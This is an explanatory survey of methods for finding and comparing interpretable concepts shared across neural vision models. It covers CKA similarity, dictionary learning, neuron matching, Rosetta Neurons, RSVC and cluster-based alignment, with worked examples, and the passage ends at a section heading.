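# Shared interpretable concepts for comparing, diagnosing and designing neural vision models

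## Vision models, their internal activations and what counts as a concept

A neural vision model is a program that turns an image into numbers and learns its behaviour by training on many images. Such models label photographs, find pictures that match a sentence and supply the visual part of larger systems. Models with different architectures and training data often respond to the same properties of images, such as curves, dog faces or printed text. Research on shared concepts tries to extract these properties in a form that people can inspect, identify which ones several models share, and use the results to diagnose and design models. A *concept* in this field is a visual property treated as one unit of a model's internal representation. A *shared concept* is one that researchers find in two or more models using a stated matching rule. A *model-specific concept* is one that a single model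 represents and that the models compared with it represent poorly or not at all.

### From pixels to activations

The model receives a colour image as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers. It passes these numbers through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. An *activation* is the vector of numbers that a layer produces for an image or for one patch of it.

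In a convolutional network, filters slide across the grid. Each filter covers a few neighbouring positions at a time and outputs a high number where its pattern occurs, so a layer with 64 filters produces 64 maps of the image. Later layers apply their filters to these maps, so each position in a later map depends on a larger area of the image. ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, has 2,048 maps in its last stage. The 2,048 numbers at one position are the activation of that region, and averaging each map over all positions gives one activation for the whole image.

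Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced the other main architecture, the vision transformer (ViT). It first cuts the image into square patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with patches 16 pixels wide gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches, each holding 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector of length 768 in the Base model, 1,024 in Large and 1,280 in Huge. The model adds a learned position code to each patch's vector and puts one extra vector, the class token, at the start of the sequence.

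Each layer then updates the vectors in two steps. Self-attention adds a weighted mix of all the other vectors to each one, and a small network transforms each vector separately and adds the result to it. Each of ViT-Base's 12 layers outputs 197 vectors, one for each patch and one for the class token. The class token's final vector serves as the activation of the whole image. Because self-attention mixes the vectors, a patch's activation in a late layer also carries information from other parts of the image.

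Convolution restricts early layers to small neighbourhoods of the image. A ViT has no such constraint and could in principle represent whole objects from its first layer. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in *From Colors to Classes* by automatically labelling neurons in all 12 layers of four ViTs with English words. Colours and textures dominated the early layers, while objects, animals and plants dominated the late ones. The early layers held fewer than 100 distinct concepts and the late layers about twice as many, partly because many early neurons duplicated each other. In the first layer of one model, for example, 19 neurons received the label "green". *From Noise to Narrative* (2025) reports a similar progression, from repetitive textures through folded curtains and mesh to dog ears and odometers. The choice of layer therefore largely determines what kind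 of concept an analysis can find.

Models also differ in what their training rewards. The ones below recur throughout the literature.

| Model | Usual architecture | Training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Convolutional | Predicting human-assigned class labels, often those of the ImageNet collection |
| ViT | Transformer | Predicting class labels, in its original form |
| DINO | Transformer | No labels; one copy of the network learns to match another copy's output on different crops of an image |
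| DINOv2 | Transformer | A development of DINO, trained on 142 million unlabelled images |
| MAE | Transformer | No labels; reconstructing parts of the image that the procedure has hidden |
| CLIP | Transformer or convolutional | Picking the text that belongs to an image, from image-text pairs on the internet |
| SigLIP | Transformer | Like CLIP, but judging each image-text pair separately |

DINO, DINOv2 and MAE are *self-supervised*, meaning that their training signal comes from the images themselves. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) recounts that attention in self-supervised ViTs can pick out objects even though the models were trained without object labels. The four ViTs that Dorszewski and colleagues labelled (a supervised one, DINOv2, MAE and CLIP) all have 12 layers and 768 dimensions, so the differences between them come from training. In CLIP, for instance,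 about a quarter of the labelled neurons in late layers matched activities such as golf or cooking, possibly because captions often mention activities.

### What a single similarity score leaves out

Comparing two models number by number does not work, because each has its own coordinate system. The 17th entry of a ResNet50 activation has no counterpart in a ViT. The usual remedy is a *representational similarity score*, and *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) counts centered kernel alignment (CKA) among the most widely used. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA for comparing networks. The idea is to compare relations between images. For each model one records how similar the activations of every pair of images are, and then measures how far the two tables of similarities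 agree. Let the rows of *X* and *Y* hold the two models' activations for the same images, with the mean of each column subtracted. The linear version is then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating or uniformly rescaling either set of activations leaves it unchanged, and the directions along which activations vary most have the greatest weight.

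CKA is very good at matching corresponding layers across networks. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks of identical design from different random starting points, then checked whether each layer was most similar to the corresponding layer in another network. It was in 99.3% of cases with linear CKA, 45.4% with linear regression and at most 15.1% with methods based on canonical correlation. The researchers nonetheless called measuring similarity between representations "an ill-defined problem", because nobody has settled which aspects of a representation the score should capture.

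Later work has made CKA scores harder to trust. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) reports that shifting the activation of a single image can push the CKA of two otherwise identical representations almost to zero while leaving the classes just as separable. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that scores also rise with model size for reasons unrelated to similarity. For unrelated activations of width *d* measured on *n* images, CKA has a baseline of the order of *d*/*n*. Two sets of independent, normally distributed random numbers, each with 1,000 rows and 768 columns, would score about 0.43. Deeper models gain a further advantage when researchers report the best match over all pairs of layers, because a high score is more likely to occur by chance when there are more pairs.

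Gröger and colleagues propose correcting the score by shuffling the images of one model many times, computing the score for each shuffle and counting only what exceeds this chance level. This correction removed most of the growing global similarity that earlier studies had reported between models, but agreement about which images are near neighbours remained. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) tested 204 pairs of models and likewise found that alignment weakens as the criterion for agreement becomes stricter.

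Even with a perfectly calibrated similarity score, two candidate replacements for a deployed model could both score 0.8 against it and still have different weaknesses. One might respond poorly to printed text, and the other might confuse the tails of two bird species. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) starts from the problem that existing scores measure how similar two networks are but not what makes them similar. Explaining this in terms of bird tails or text requires units smaller than a whole layer.

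### Three definitions of a concept

In the first large-scale attempt to find such units, *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) examined single neurons. They assembled images in which people had outlined or tagged 1,197 colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. For each convolutional unit, they marked the regions with the strongest 0.5% of its responses, then divided the area these regions shared with each human outline by the total area covered by either. A unit counted as a detector if this ratio exceeded 0.04. Randomly rotating one layer's coordinate system cut the number of distinct concepts detected by 80%, although the rotated layer contained the same information. Single units were therefore easier to interpret than arbitrary mixtures of them.

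The method could find only concepts that were already in its list. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) also objects that the threshold is very low and that an overlap does not show whether the network uses the unit for anything. Most later work no longer limits concepts to single neurons, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. It defines a concept in one of three other ways.

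*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) represents a concept as a direction in activation space, which the user defines with example images. The method, TCAV, takes a few dozen images of, say, striped things and a set of random images, trains a linear classifier to separate their activations, and uses the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary as the "striped" direction. The TCAV score for zebras is the fraction of zebra images for which a small step in that direction raises the model's zebra output. Even a random set of images yields a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with new random images, and discard concepts whose scores do not differ consistently from 0.5.

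A direction can express degree (more or less striped) and combination (striped and furry). It also allows an *intervention*, in which a researcher changes the concept inside the model and checks whether the output changes as predicted. A direction cannot express a property that the model encodes in a strongly non-linear way. It also does not transfer between models by itself, because a direction has 2,048 entries in ResNet50's last stage and 768 in ViT-Base, and neither model contains a mapping between the two.

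Automatic Concept Extraction (ACE), published in 2019, treats a concept as a cluster of image segments and needs no examples from the user. It cuts images of one class into segments, computes their activations and groups segments with similar activations, so a cluster might contain mostly wheels. Clusters are easy to look at, and their centres lie close to activations that really occur. But every segment belongs to exactly one cluster, a weakness that Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*. A segment showing a wheel on wet asphalt has to count as either wheel or asphalt.

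Kondapaneni and colleagues define a concept as the class of images that produce similar activation patterns. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) use a graded version, in which a concept is a list of 22,248 non-negative weights, one for each image in a fixed collection of object photographs. Models are much easier to compare this way because the lists refer to the same images whatever the width of the layer, and this allowed them to compare 162 models. However, the concepts depend on the collection. They cannot include a property that none of the images shows, or separate two properties that always occur together in the images, such as boats and water. A list of images also gives no direct way to change the concept inside the model.

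In practice the definitions overlap. A cluster has a centre, which is a point in activation space, and ranking images along a direction produces a set of images. Many papers use one definition to extract concepts and another to compare them. The strength of a claim that two models "share" a concept depends on the definition used to match them.

### Dictionary learning

Most extraction methods have a common mathematical form, which Fel and colleagues set out. Collect the activations of *n* patches as the rows of a matrix *A* with *d* columns. Then look for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to it:

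$$A \approx UW$$

*W* is the dictionary, and each of its *k* rows, of length *d*, is read as a concept. *U* has *n* rows and *k* columns, and its entries, the *coefficients*, measure how strongly each concept is present in each patch. The procedure adjusts both matrices to minimize the sum of squared differences between *A* and *UW*. The methods differ in their constraints on *U* and *W*. Clustering, as in ACE, gives each patch one coefficient of 1 and sets the rest to 0. Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the concepts to be at right angles and allows negative values. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) allows no negative entries in either matrix, so concepts can only add to one another, not cancel.

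As an invented example, suppose each activation has three numbers and the dictionary holds two concepts, "stripes" = (2, 0, 1) and "grass" = (0, 1, 1).

| Patch | Activation | Stripes coefficient | Grass coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra flank | (6, 0, 3) | 3 | 0 |
| Meadow | (0, 2, 2) | 0 | 2 |
| Zebra legs in grass | (2, 2, 3) | 1 | 2 |

The third row is 1 × (2, 0, 1) + 2 × (0, 1, 1) = (2, 2, 3). Clustering would have to assign this patch to one concept, whereas NMF can record both. Real activations never fit this exactly, and a real method is given only the activation column and has to find the concept vectors and coefficients. The size of a coefficient means little by itself, since doubling a concept vector and halving its coefficients leaves the product unchanged.

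The non-negativity constraint in NMF reduces reconstruction accuracy only slightly. On the last layer of ResNet50, averaged over ten ImageNet classes, Fel and colleagues measured a relative reconstruction error of 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for clustering. PCA has the lowest error by construction, but it finds directions of variation, so it can miss what all images of a class have in common, such as the dog's head in pictures of dogs.

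Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) built NMF into a complete procedure in *CRAFT*, which several later comparison methods reuse. CRAFT collects the images that a model assigns to one class, correctly or not, cuts crops from them, and factorizes the crops' activations. NMF requires activations without negative values. Any layer that ends in ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero, produces such activations. For a new image, CRAFT keeps the dictionary fixed and computes only the coefficients. If a concept seems to mix several things, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for it and factorizes their activations again at an earlier layer, where those things may still be separate.

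A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) has the same form, but a small trained network computes the coefficients. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) uses the TopK version and extends it to several models at once. In this version, the network subtracts a learned offset from the activation and multiplies the result by a learned matrix to get one candidate coefficient per concept. It then keeps the *K* largest coefficients and sets the others to zero. Multiplying the remaining coefficients by the dictionary gives the reconstruction, and training reduces its error. With *K* = 1, the patch of zebra legs would keep only its grass coefficient of 2 and lose the stripes. The reconstruction would be (0, 2, 2) instead of (2, 2, 3), a squared error of 5. With *K* = 2, the reconstruction would be exact.

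Because only a limited number of concepts can be active at once, the dictionary can contain far more concepts than the activation has dimensions. Each patch still has a short description, while the whole collection can draw on thousands of concepts. However, Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) note in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* that small changes in an SAE's settings can produce very different concepts with similar reconstruction error, so a low error does not identify one correct dictionary.

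### Showing a concept and measuring its importance

These methods all output vectors and coefficients, so people need a visual display to name a concept. The most common display is a grid of the images or crops with the highest coefficients. If nine crops show blue jay tails, the viewer calls the concept "blue jay tail". A heatmap shows which parts of an image are involved, either by colouring each patch according to its coefficient or by tracing the coefficient back to the pixels that influence it. A third technique, activation maximization, synthesizes an image. An optimizer starts from an arbitrary image and changes its pixels step by step to raise the chosen coefficient, with a penalty that keeps the result from becoming noise.

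Top images, heatmaps and synthesized pictures can all mislead. The top images are a tiny part of the data, and Kondapaneni and colleagues warn that two models can have the same top images for a concept while their coefficients on all other images are unrelated. So when a concept matches poorly between models, they also show the images where estimates from the second model's activations are furthest above or below the actual coefficient. A heatmap marks a location but doesn't show whether the colour, shape or texture there matters. Synthesized pictures depend on the penalty as well as on the model.

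"Importance" has two meanings in this literature. A concept's importance for reconstruction is how much worse the approximation of the activations becomes without it. Its importance for the output is how much the model's prediction changes without it. Fel and colleagues give the example of grass in a photograph of a St Bernard, which may account for much of the activation but contribute nothing to the label. If the model's zebra score in the invented example above is the first number minus the second plus the third, grass is likewise more important than stripes for reconstruction but has no effect on the output. The patch of zebra legs scores 2 − 2 + 3 = 3. Removing grass produces a squared reconstruction error of 8 and leaves the score at 3, whereas removing stripes produces an error of only 5 but lowers the score to 0.

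TCAV estimates a concept's importance to the output from the slope of the prediction along that concept's direction. CRAFT varies all the concept coefficients at random and calculates how much of the resulting variation in the output involves each concept, a quantity called the total Sobol index. Mahner and colleagues measure how much a concept contributes to reconstructing the similarities between images, so their values can't be compared with output-based ones.

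### Three proposed uses and the evidence each needs

Researchers propose using concepts to compare models, diagnose failures and guide training or design. A list of readable concepts is a starting point for each of these uses, but it is not enough on its own.

If a comparison finds that one model has a blue jay tail concept and another lacks it, the difference must come from the models, not from the extraction or the matching rule. Kondapaneni and colleagues test this by replacing a concept's coefficients in the first model with values predicted from the second model's activations, then measuring how much the first model's outputs change. They use values predicted from the first model's own activations as a baseline, so that ordinary prediction error is not mistaken for a difference between models.

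Diagnosing an error requires confirming its cause. In the opening example of the CRAFT paper, a ResNet50 labels a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel", and the two most influential concepts resemble dirt and ski trousers. Fel and colleagues point out that dirt is common in images of the class "shovel" and that people often wear ski trousers to clear snow with one. This explanation is plausible, and the importance scores support it with respect to the model's output. Confirming it would require an intervention, such as removing the two concepts and checking that "shovel" disappears, and evidence that the same cause produces errors on other images. Their experiments with human participants instead tested whether explanations help people predict a model's outputs on new images. CRAFT significantly improved these predictions in two of three scenarios.

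A method helps with training or design if it produces a better model than one built without it, given the same data and computing budget. The comparison should also include simpler ways of making the same choice, such as picking the model with the highest validation accuracy. Thasarathan and colleagues list new architectures among the reasons for studying what models represent, but finding that one architecture lacks a concept does not establish that adding it would improve accuracy or robustness.

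## Matching concepts that were extracted from each model separately

The most direct way to find shared concepts is to extract units from each model separately, run all the models on the same images and look for units that respond alike. The units can be single neurons, clusters or dictionary concepts. Each unit produces a list of responses, one per image or patch, and researchers can correlate these lists even if one comes from a ResNet and the other from a ViT. They then need a rule for deciding from the correlations which units match, and the choice of rule strongly affects how many concepts count as shared.

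### Matching single neurons

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four convolutional networks of the same design on ImageNet from different random starting points. The networks reached almost identical accuracies, between 58.65% and 58.84%. The researchers recorded each neuron's responses to the validation images and computed its Pearson correlation with every neuron in the same layer of another network:

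$$r(u,v)=\frac{\sum_i (u_i-\bar u)(v_i-\bar v)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (u_i-\bar u)^2\;\sum_i (v_i-\bar v)^2}}$$

*u* and *v* are the two lists of responses, and the bars mark their means. A value of 1 means the responses rise and fall together, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

Li and colleagues compared two matching rules. Greedy matching gives each neuron in network A its most correlated counterpart in network B, even if another neuron already has that counterpart. One-to-one matching allows each neuron a single partner and chooses the assignment with the highest total correlation, which the Hungarian algorithm can find efficiently. Later work often uses a third rule, mutual nearest neighbours, which keeps a pair only if each unit is the other's closest counterpart. In this invented example, network A has two face neurons and network B has one:

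| | B: face | B: wheel |
|---|---|---|
| A: face from the front | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| A: face in profile | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Greedy matching pairs both of A's neurons with B's face neuron, for a mean correlation of 0.85. One-to-one matching must pair the profile neuron with B's wheel neuron, which lowers the mean to 0.55. Mutual nearest-neighbour matching pairs only A's front-view neuron with B's face neuron. The profile neuron therefore counts as shared, badly matched or unmatched, depending on the rule.

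Li and colleagues suspected that real networks use different numbers of filters for the same concept. One network might use six filters for faces and another five. One-to-one and greedy matching agreed for most neurons, especially the well-matched ones, but where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. Even with greedy matching, many neurons had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. The share of neurons without one was 17% in the first convolutional layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth.

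Li and colleagues tested whether a neuron with no single match in another network could be matched to a small group of neurons instead. They predicted each neuron in one network from the neurons in the other using the *lasso*, a form of linear regression with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. Reasonably good predictions needed an average of 4.7 neurons in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. Predictions for the later layers were poor even without the penalty, and the researchers could not explain why.

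One possible reason is that networks mix the same features differently. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) shows how this weakens matches between neurons. Suppose each neuron in network A responds to one feature, and a neuron in network B responds equally to three unrelated ones. The B neuron's correlation with its best match in A is then only 1/√3, or about 0.58, although both networks represent all three features. For a neuron that mixes *n* features in this way, the correlation is 1/√*n*.

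The researchers confirmed the effect in small artificial networks that had to store 64 known features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Two networks trained from different starting points arranged their shared features so differently that almost no neuron had a matching score above 0.5. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder separately on each network and matched the autoencoders' concepts instead of the neurons. This greatly raised the scores for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons, but lowered them for those with 8, possibly because those two networks had few features in common. Matching concepts also raised scores in the deep layers of ImageNet networks. A low rate of neuron matches is therefore weak evidence that two models represent different things.

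One-to-one matching also requires equal numbers of units. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) removed this restriction by letting a unit divide its weight among several partners, so a layer of 768 neurons can be compared with one of 2,048.

### Rosetta Neurons

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) extended neuron matching to models with different architectures and training. The researchers used five recognition models (a supervised ResNet50, ResNet50 versions of DINO and CLIP, a DINO ViT and MAE) and three image generators. A generator makes pictures from random numbers and can't take an image as input, so the researchers had the generator produce the test images, typically 1,600, and fed these to the recognition models to get activations from every model for the same pictures.

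The procedure resizes the activation maps of two neurons to the same dimensions and correlates them over all images and positions. Neurons from any layer can match. For each neuron, it finds the *K* = 5 most correlated neurons in the other model, and it keeps a pair only if each neuron is among the other's five. If a generator neuron has a partner in every recognition model, the whole group counts as a Rosetta Neuron. Matching each recognition model only with the generator requires fewer comparisons than matching every pair of models, but it misses any concept for which the generator has no matching neuron. Finally, the procedure matches the generator with itself to merge neurons that respond almost identically.

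About 50 concepts typically emerged. For pictures of the tench, a fish that anglers often hold up in photos, the concepts included the fish, the person's head, hand and shirt, and contours, shading and skin tone. Because one of the models can generate images, the researchers could synthesize pictures that strongly activate a matched pair. These pictures showed, for example, that one concept stood for the colour red, while its heatmaps alone would also have fitted "hat".

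The matches also improved image inversion, which searches for the random numbers from which a generator would reproduce a given photograph. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, rewarding agreement between matched neurons raised the pixel accuracy of the reproductions from 13.99 to 15.42 on the standard PSNR scale, so the matches carry usable information about image content. But they can rest on coincidence. In one picture of a dog with its mouth closed, the matched "tongue" neurons of both the generator and DINO were active where a tongue would normally be. The researchers also failed to find matches in diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many steps.

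Matching by mutual nearest neighbours sets no minimum correlation, so it finds at least one match between any two networks, because the most correlated pair is always mutual. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) measured how many matches arise by chance in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, which extended the search to much larger models and to one-step diffusion generators. They shuffled the image positions for one model in each pair, so that its neurons no longer responded to the same input as the other model's. Between 20 and 100 matches remained, even with *K* = 1. Untrained networks also produced a few. Increasing *K* adds pairs, so a count of shared neurons means little without the value of *K* and a chance baseline. Requiring matches in several models at once, as in the 2023 work, makes coincidences rarer.

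### Rosetta concepts in video transformers

*Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (Kowal, Dave and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to concepts that can span many neurons in video transformers. The method divides each video into regions that extend through space and time by grouping positions with similar activations, then clusters similar regions from different videos. Each cluster is a concept, and its mask marks the parts of each video that belong to it.

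The researchers matched concepts by comparing masks. For *D* models with masks *B*₁ to *B*ᴰ, the score is the volume that all the masks cover divided by the volume that at least one of them covers:

$$R=\frac{|B_1\cap B_2\cap\dots\cap B_D|}{|B_1\cup B_2\cup\dots\cup B_D|}$$

Computing this for every combination quickly becomes impractical. With 100 concepts in each of four models, there are 100⁴, or 100 million, combinations. Kowal and colleagues therefore kept only the 15% of concepts in each model that mattered most for its output, which in this example would leave 15 concepts per model and about 50,000 combinations. Removing a single concept barely affects a transformer, so they measured importance by masking large random sets of concepts thousands of times and recording how much performance fell. They also used these importance scores to prune a model.

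They then discarded any combination with an overlap of 0.15 or less before adding another model. This second filter removes no combination that would have passed in the end, because adding a mask can never raise the overlap. It can only shrink the region that all the masks share and enlarge the region they cover together.

The test covered four models: one that tracks hidden objects, a supervised and a self-supervised version of the video model VideoMAE, and the video-text model InternVideo. The researchers used videos of two actions, rolling an object across a flat surface and dropping an object behind another, and found 40 matches, each with one concept from every model. The mean overlap was 17.1% for these matches, compared with 0.6% for all possible four-way combinations. Concepts in early layers divided the video by position, while those in middle layers followed individual objects.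 All the models except the hidden-object tracker, whose training videos were synthetic, also had concepts that followed hands.

The procedure accepts only matches above 15%, so their mean had to exceed 15%, and at 17.1% it did so only narrowly. This makes the contrast with the 0.6% baseline less impressive. A more informative baseline would be the number of four-way matches that pass the same filters after shuffling the videos. Overlapping masks also show only that the concepts cover the same place, possibly for different reasons. One model might respond to a moving ball because it moves and another because it is round.

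### Predicting one model's concepts from another's activations

Neuron and mask matching both look for a single counterpart. The method of Kondapaneni and colleagues, called RSVC, drops this requirement. It tests whether the second model's activations contain enough information to predict how strongly the first model's concept is present in each patch. It works on one class at a time, in five steps:

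1. Take a sample of 100 images per model that the model assigns to the class. Cut each image into 16 patches of 64 by 64 pixels, enlarge the patches to full input size and record their activations in a chosen layer, usually the last one before the classifier.
2. Factorize each model's activations into ten concepts, as in CRAFT. ResNets allow ordinary NMF. ViT activations can be negative, so for these the researchers use a variant in which concepts may have negative entries but coefficients may not.
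3. Pool the patches from both models and recompute all the coefficients on the pooled set, keeping the concepts fixed.
4. Train a lasso regression to predict the coefficients of each concept in model 1 from the activations of model 2.
5. On new images, correlate the predicted coefficients with the actual ones. This correlation is the similarity score of the concept.

In the notation of dictionary learning, with *A* for activations and *U* for coefficients, step 4 looks for a weight matrix *V* with few non-zero entries such that

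$$A_2V \approx U_1$$

The researchers also run the procedure in the other direction, because model 2 may be able to predict all of model 1's concepts even if model 1 can't predict all of model 2's. They then predict each model's coefficients from its own activations. This gives a ceiling for the score, since the coefficients come from an imperfect factorization and even the model's own activations can't predict them perfectly.

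In an invented example, model 1 has a "blue jay tail" concept, and the researchers predict the concept's coefficients on six patches from the activations of models 2 and 3.

| Patch | Actual coefficient | Predicted from model 2 | Predicted from model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Branch | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Head of the bird | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Tail, half hidden | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Tail, folded | 3 | 3 | 1 |
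| Tail, spread | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Each column has a mean of 2. For model 2, the products of the deviations from the mean add up to 24, so the correlation is 24/√(30 × 20) = 0.98. For model 3, the products add up to only 3, so the correlation is 3/√(30 × 10) = 0.17. But the spread tail has the highest value in every column, so someone who looked only at the top patch would conclude that all three models share the concept. The regression makes this mistake more likely because it minimizes squared errors, which gives the largest coefficients the most influence. The largest over- and underestimates reveal the mismatch. For model 3, these are sky and the half-hidden tail.

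#### A planted difference

The true differences between real models are unknown, so the researchers first created a known one. They trained two ResNet-18s from scratch on NABirds, a collection of bird photographs, and added a pink square of 20 by 20 pixels to some of the images. For one model, the square appeared on 70% of the images of the common eider, a sea duck, and so helped to identify it. For the other, it appeared on half the images of every class and so carried no information about the class. Every eider test image had the square, but many patches of these images did not contain it because it was small.

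RSVC found a concept in the first model that responded mainly to the square. Its similarity score, computed using the second model's activations, was about zero. Two other eider concepts, for the bird's black-and-white plumage and for water, had high scores, so the method detected the planted difference without marking every concept as different. This was an easy case because the object was conspicuous and the second model was trained specifically to ignore it. The experiment does not show how often RSVC misses subtler differences or reports false ones.

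#### Four pairs of real models

Kondapaneni and colleagues then compared four pairs of models, two with clearly different accuracy and two with similar accuracy.

| Pair | Data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 70.6% and 79.8% |
| ViT-S and ViT-L (small and large) | ImageNet | 81.3% and 85.8% |
| ResNet-50 and ViT-S | ImageNet | 79.8% and 81.3% |
| DINO and MAE, both ViT-B | NABirds, after fine-tuning | 71.2% each |

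Most concepts had similarity scores above 0.6. The researchers also estimated each concept's importance for the model's output by raising its coefficient from zero to its actual value and averaging the slope of the output along the way. ResNets had many concepts with low similarity that contributed little to the output. Every pair except DINO and MAE also had several concepts with low or medium similarity and medium or high importance. These are the best candidates for real differences in how the models classify images.

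Further comparisons tested whether the scores respond sensibly to changes in training. Two ResNet-18s trained on NABirds from different starting points had very similar concepts. Leaving out 169 classes of water birds made the concepts only slightly less similar, although accuracy fell from 34% to 25%. Adding car photographs changed the concepts much more, and pretraining on ImageNet changed them the most. The average similarity was 0.80 between DINO and MAE, and 0.89 between two DINO models fine-tuned with different random seeds. The difference between the two pretraining methods is therefore real but modest, and more than half of the shortfall from a perfect score of 1 appears even when only the seed changes.

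#### Does a poorly predicted concept matter?

A low correlation could come from patches that don't influence the classification. The replacement test checks for this by swapping a concept's actual coefficients for predicted ones. The researchers compared a version with coefficients predicted from model 2 to a baseline with coefficients predicted from model 1 itself. For each, they rebuilt model 1's activations from the dictionary and passed them to its classifier. They then measured how much the two versions differed in activations, class probabilities and final label.

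The lower a concept's similarity was relative to the same-model baseline, the more replacing it changed the activations. Changes in the output probabilities and final labels also depended on the concept's importance, and replacing unimportant concepts had no visible effect on the output. These trends roughly held for all four model pairs. A given loss of similarity had a larger effect for DINO and MAE than for the other pairs, possibly because this was the only pair tested on the bird images of NABirds.

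This is good evidence that RSVC's scores, combined with importance, identify differences that affect a model's own computation. It does not show that these differences explain why one model labels an image correctly and the other doesn't, which would require linking particular concepts to particular disagreements.

#### Hands lifting a barbell

Kondapaneni and colleagues' most detailed example comes from the ImageNet class "barbell". ResNet-50 has a concept that responds to hands and arms lifting a barbell. Predictions of this concept from ViT-S activations are too high for images that focus on weight plates and too low for images with hands, people and squat racks. The researchers infer that ViT-S does not represent "hands lifting weights" as such. ViT-S, in turn, has a concept for mixed fruit that includes strawberries, and ResNet-50's activations could not reproduce this concept at all.

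To check their descriptions, the researchers gave GPT-4o, an AI model that accepts images, the concept's top patches and the patches with the largest overestimates. Like the researchers, GPT-4o described the difference as people lifting weights versus gym equipment. This supports their interpretation, but both were interpreting small sets of extreme examples, and the published cases are a selection.

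RSVC also provides only limited evidence that a concept is "missing". The score is low if a weighted sum of a limited number of activations in one layer fails to reproduce the coefficients, but the information might still exist in another layer or in a non-linear form. A stronger lasso penalty also lowers the scores, and extracting 20 concepts per class instead of ten adds a disproportionate number of dissimilar ones.

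### Comparing clusters across vision transformers

Directions and weighted sums can't represent a concept whose activations lie along a curve. In *Beyond Scalars*, Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2024) therefore define a concept as a cluster of any shape in activation space. They compared four ViT-Base models: CLIP, DINO, MAE and one trained on class labels. From each layer, they took about 316,000 activations of image regions, compressed them from 768 to 50 dimensions with a method designed to keep nearby activations close together, and searched for dense clusters. Each region receives a degree of membership in every cluster, so it can belong partly to several concepts or to none.

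To compare two models, the method considers every pair of image regions *i* and *j*. It measures how different their memberships are in model *P* and how different they are in model *Q*, and averages the disagreement:

$$\text{alignment}=1-\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl|\,d(P_i,P_j)-d(Q_i,Q_j)\,\bigr|$$

where *N* is the number of regions and *d* is the difference between two lists of memberships. Two models agree if they group the same regions together and keep the same regions apart. Applying the same calculation to one concept from each model gives a distance between those concepts, and the Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total distance.

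For layer 6 of DINO and MAE, the closest pairs included zebra stripes and blurred surfaces. The most distant included a fine, complex texture and a fog-like pattern that also occurred in fountains. One-to-one matching forces such distant concepts into pairs, so the distance between them is more informative than the pairing itself. Across all the models, the first six layers aligned better than the later ones. The self-supervised DINO and MAE were more similar to each other than to CLIP or the supervised model.

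Vielhaben and colleagues' main finding is that more supervision is associated with less semantic structure. They drew maps in which nearby points represent similar concepts. At layer 11, dog concepts formed a distinct group in CLIP, DINO and MAE, and in DINO and MAE, necks, shoulders and legs were also close together. The supervised model's concepts were much less organized. The researchers suggest that training on labels may push similar classes apart to avoid confusion, which could make the model less useful for other tasks.

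This evidence is suggestive at best. It comes from one model per training method, CLIP was also trained on different data, and the judgement about organization is based on looking at maps. The supervised model's activations became much harder to compress from layer 8 onwards, and Vielhaben and colleagues trust its clusters less in those layers. Some of the apparent disorder could therefore come from the method.

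The alignment scores need a baseline. In the late layers, two runs of the clustering on the same model agreed at only about 0.84 for most models, so a score of 0.8 between two models could be close to the maximum. Chance agreement can also be high. If two unrelated methods each divided the regions into 100 equal clusters without partial membership, they would agree on about 98% of pairs, because both would put almost every pair in different clusters. For image regions, curved clusters had only a small advantage over ordinary round ones. Neighbouring layers of a model should resemble each other most, and this held for 90 to 100% of layers with curved clusters, compared with 81 to 100% with round ones. The gain was larger for the class token.

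### Split concepts, unequal effects and rising cost

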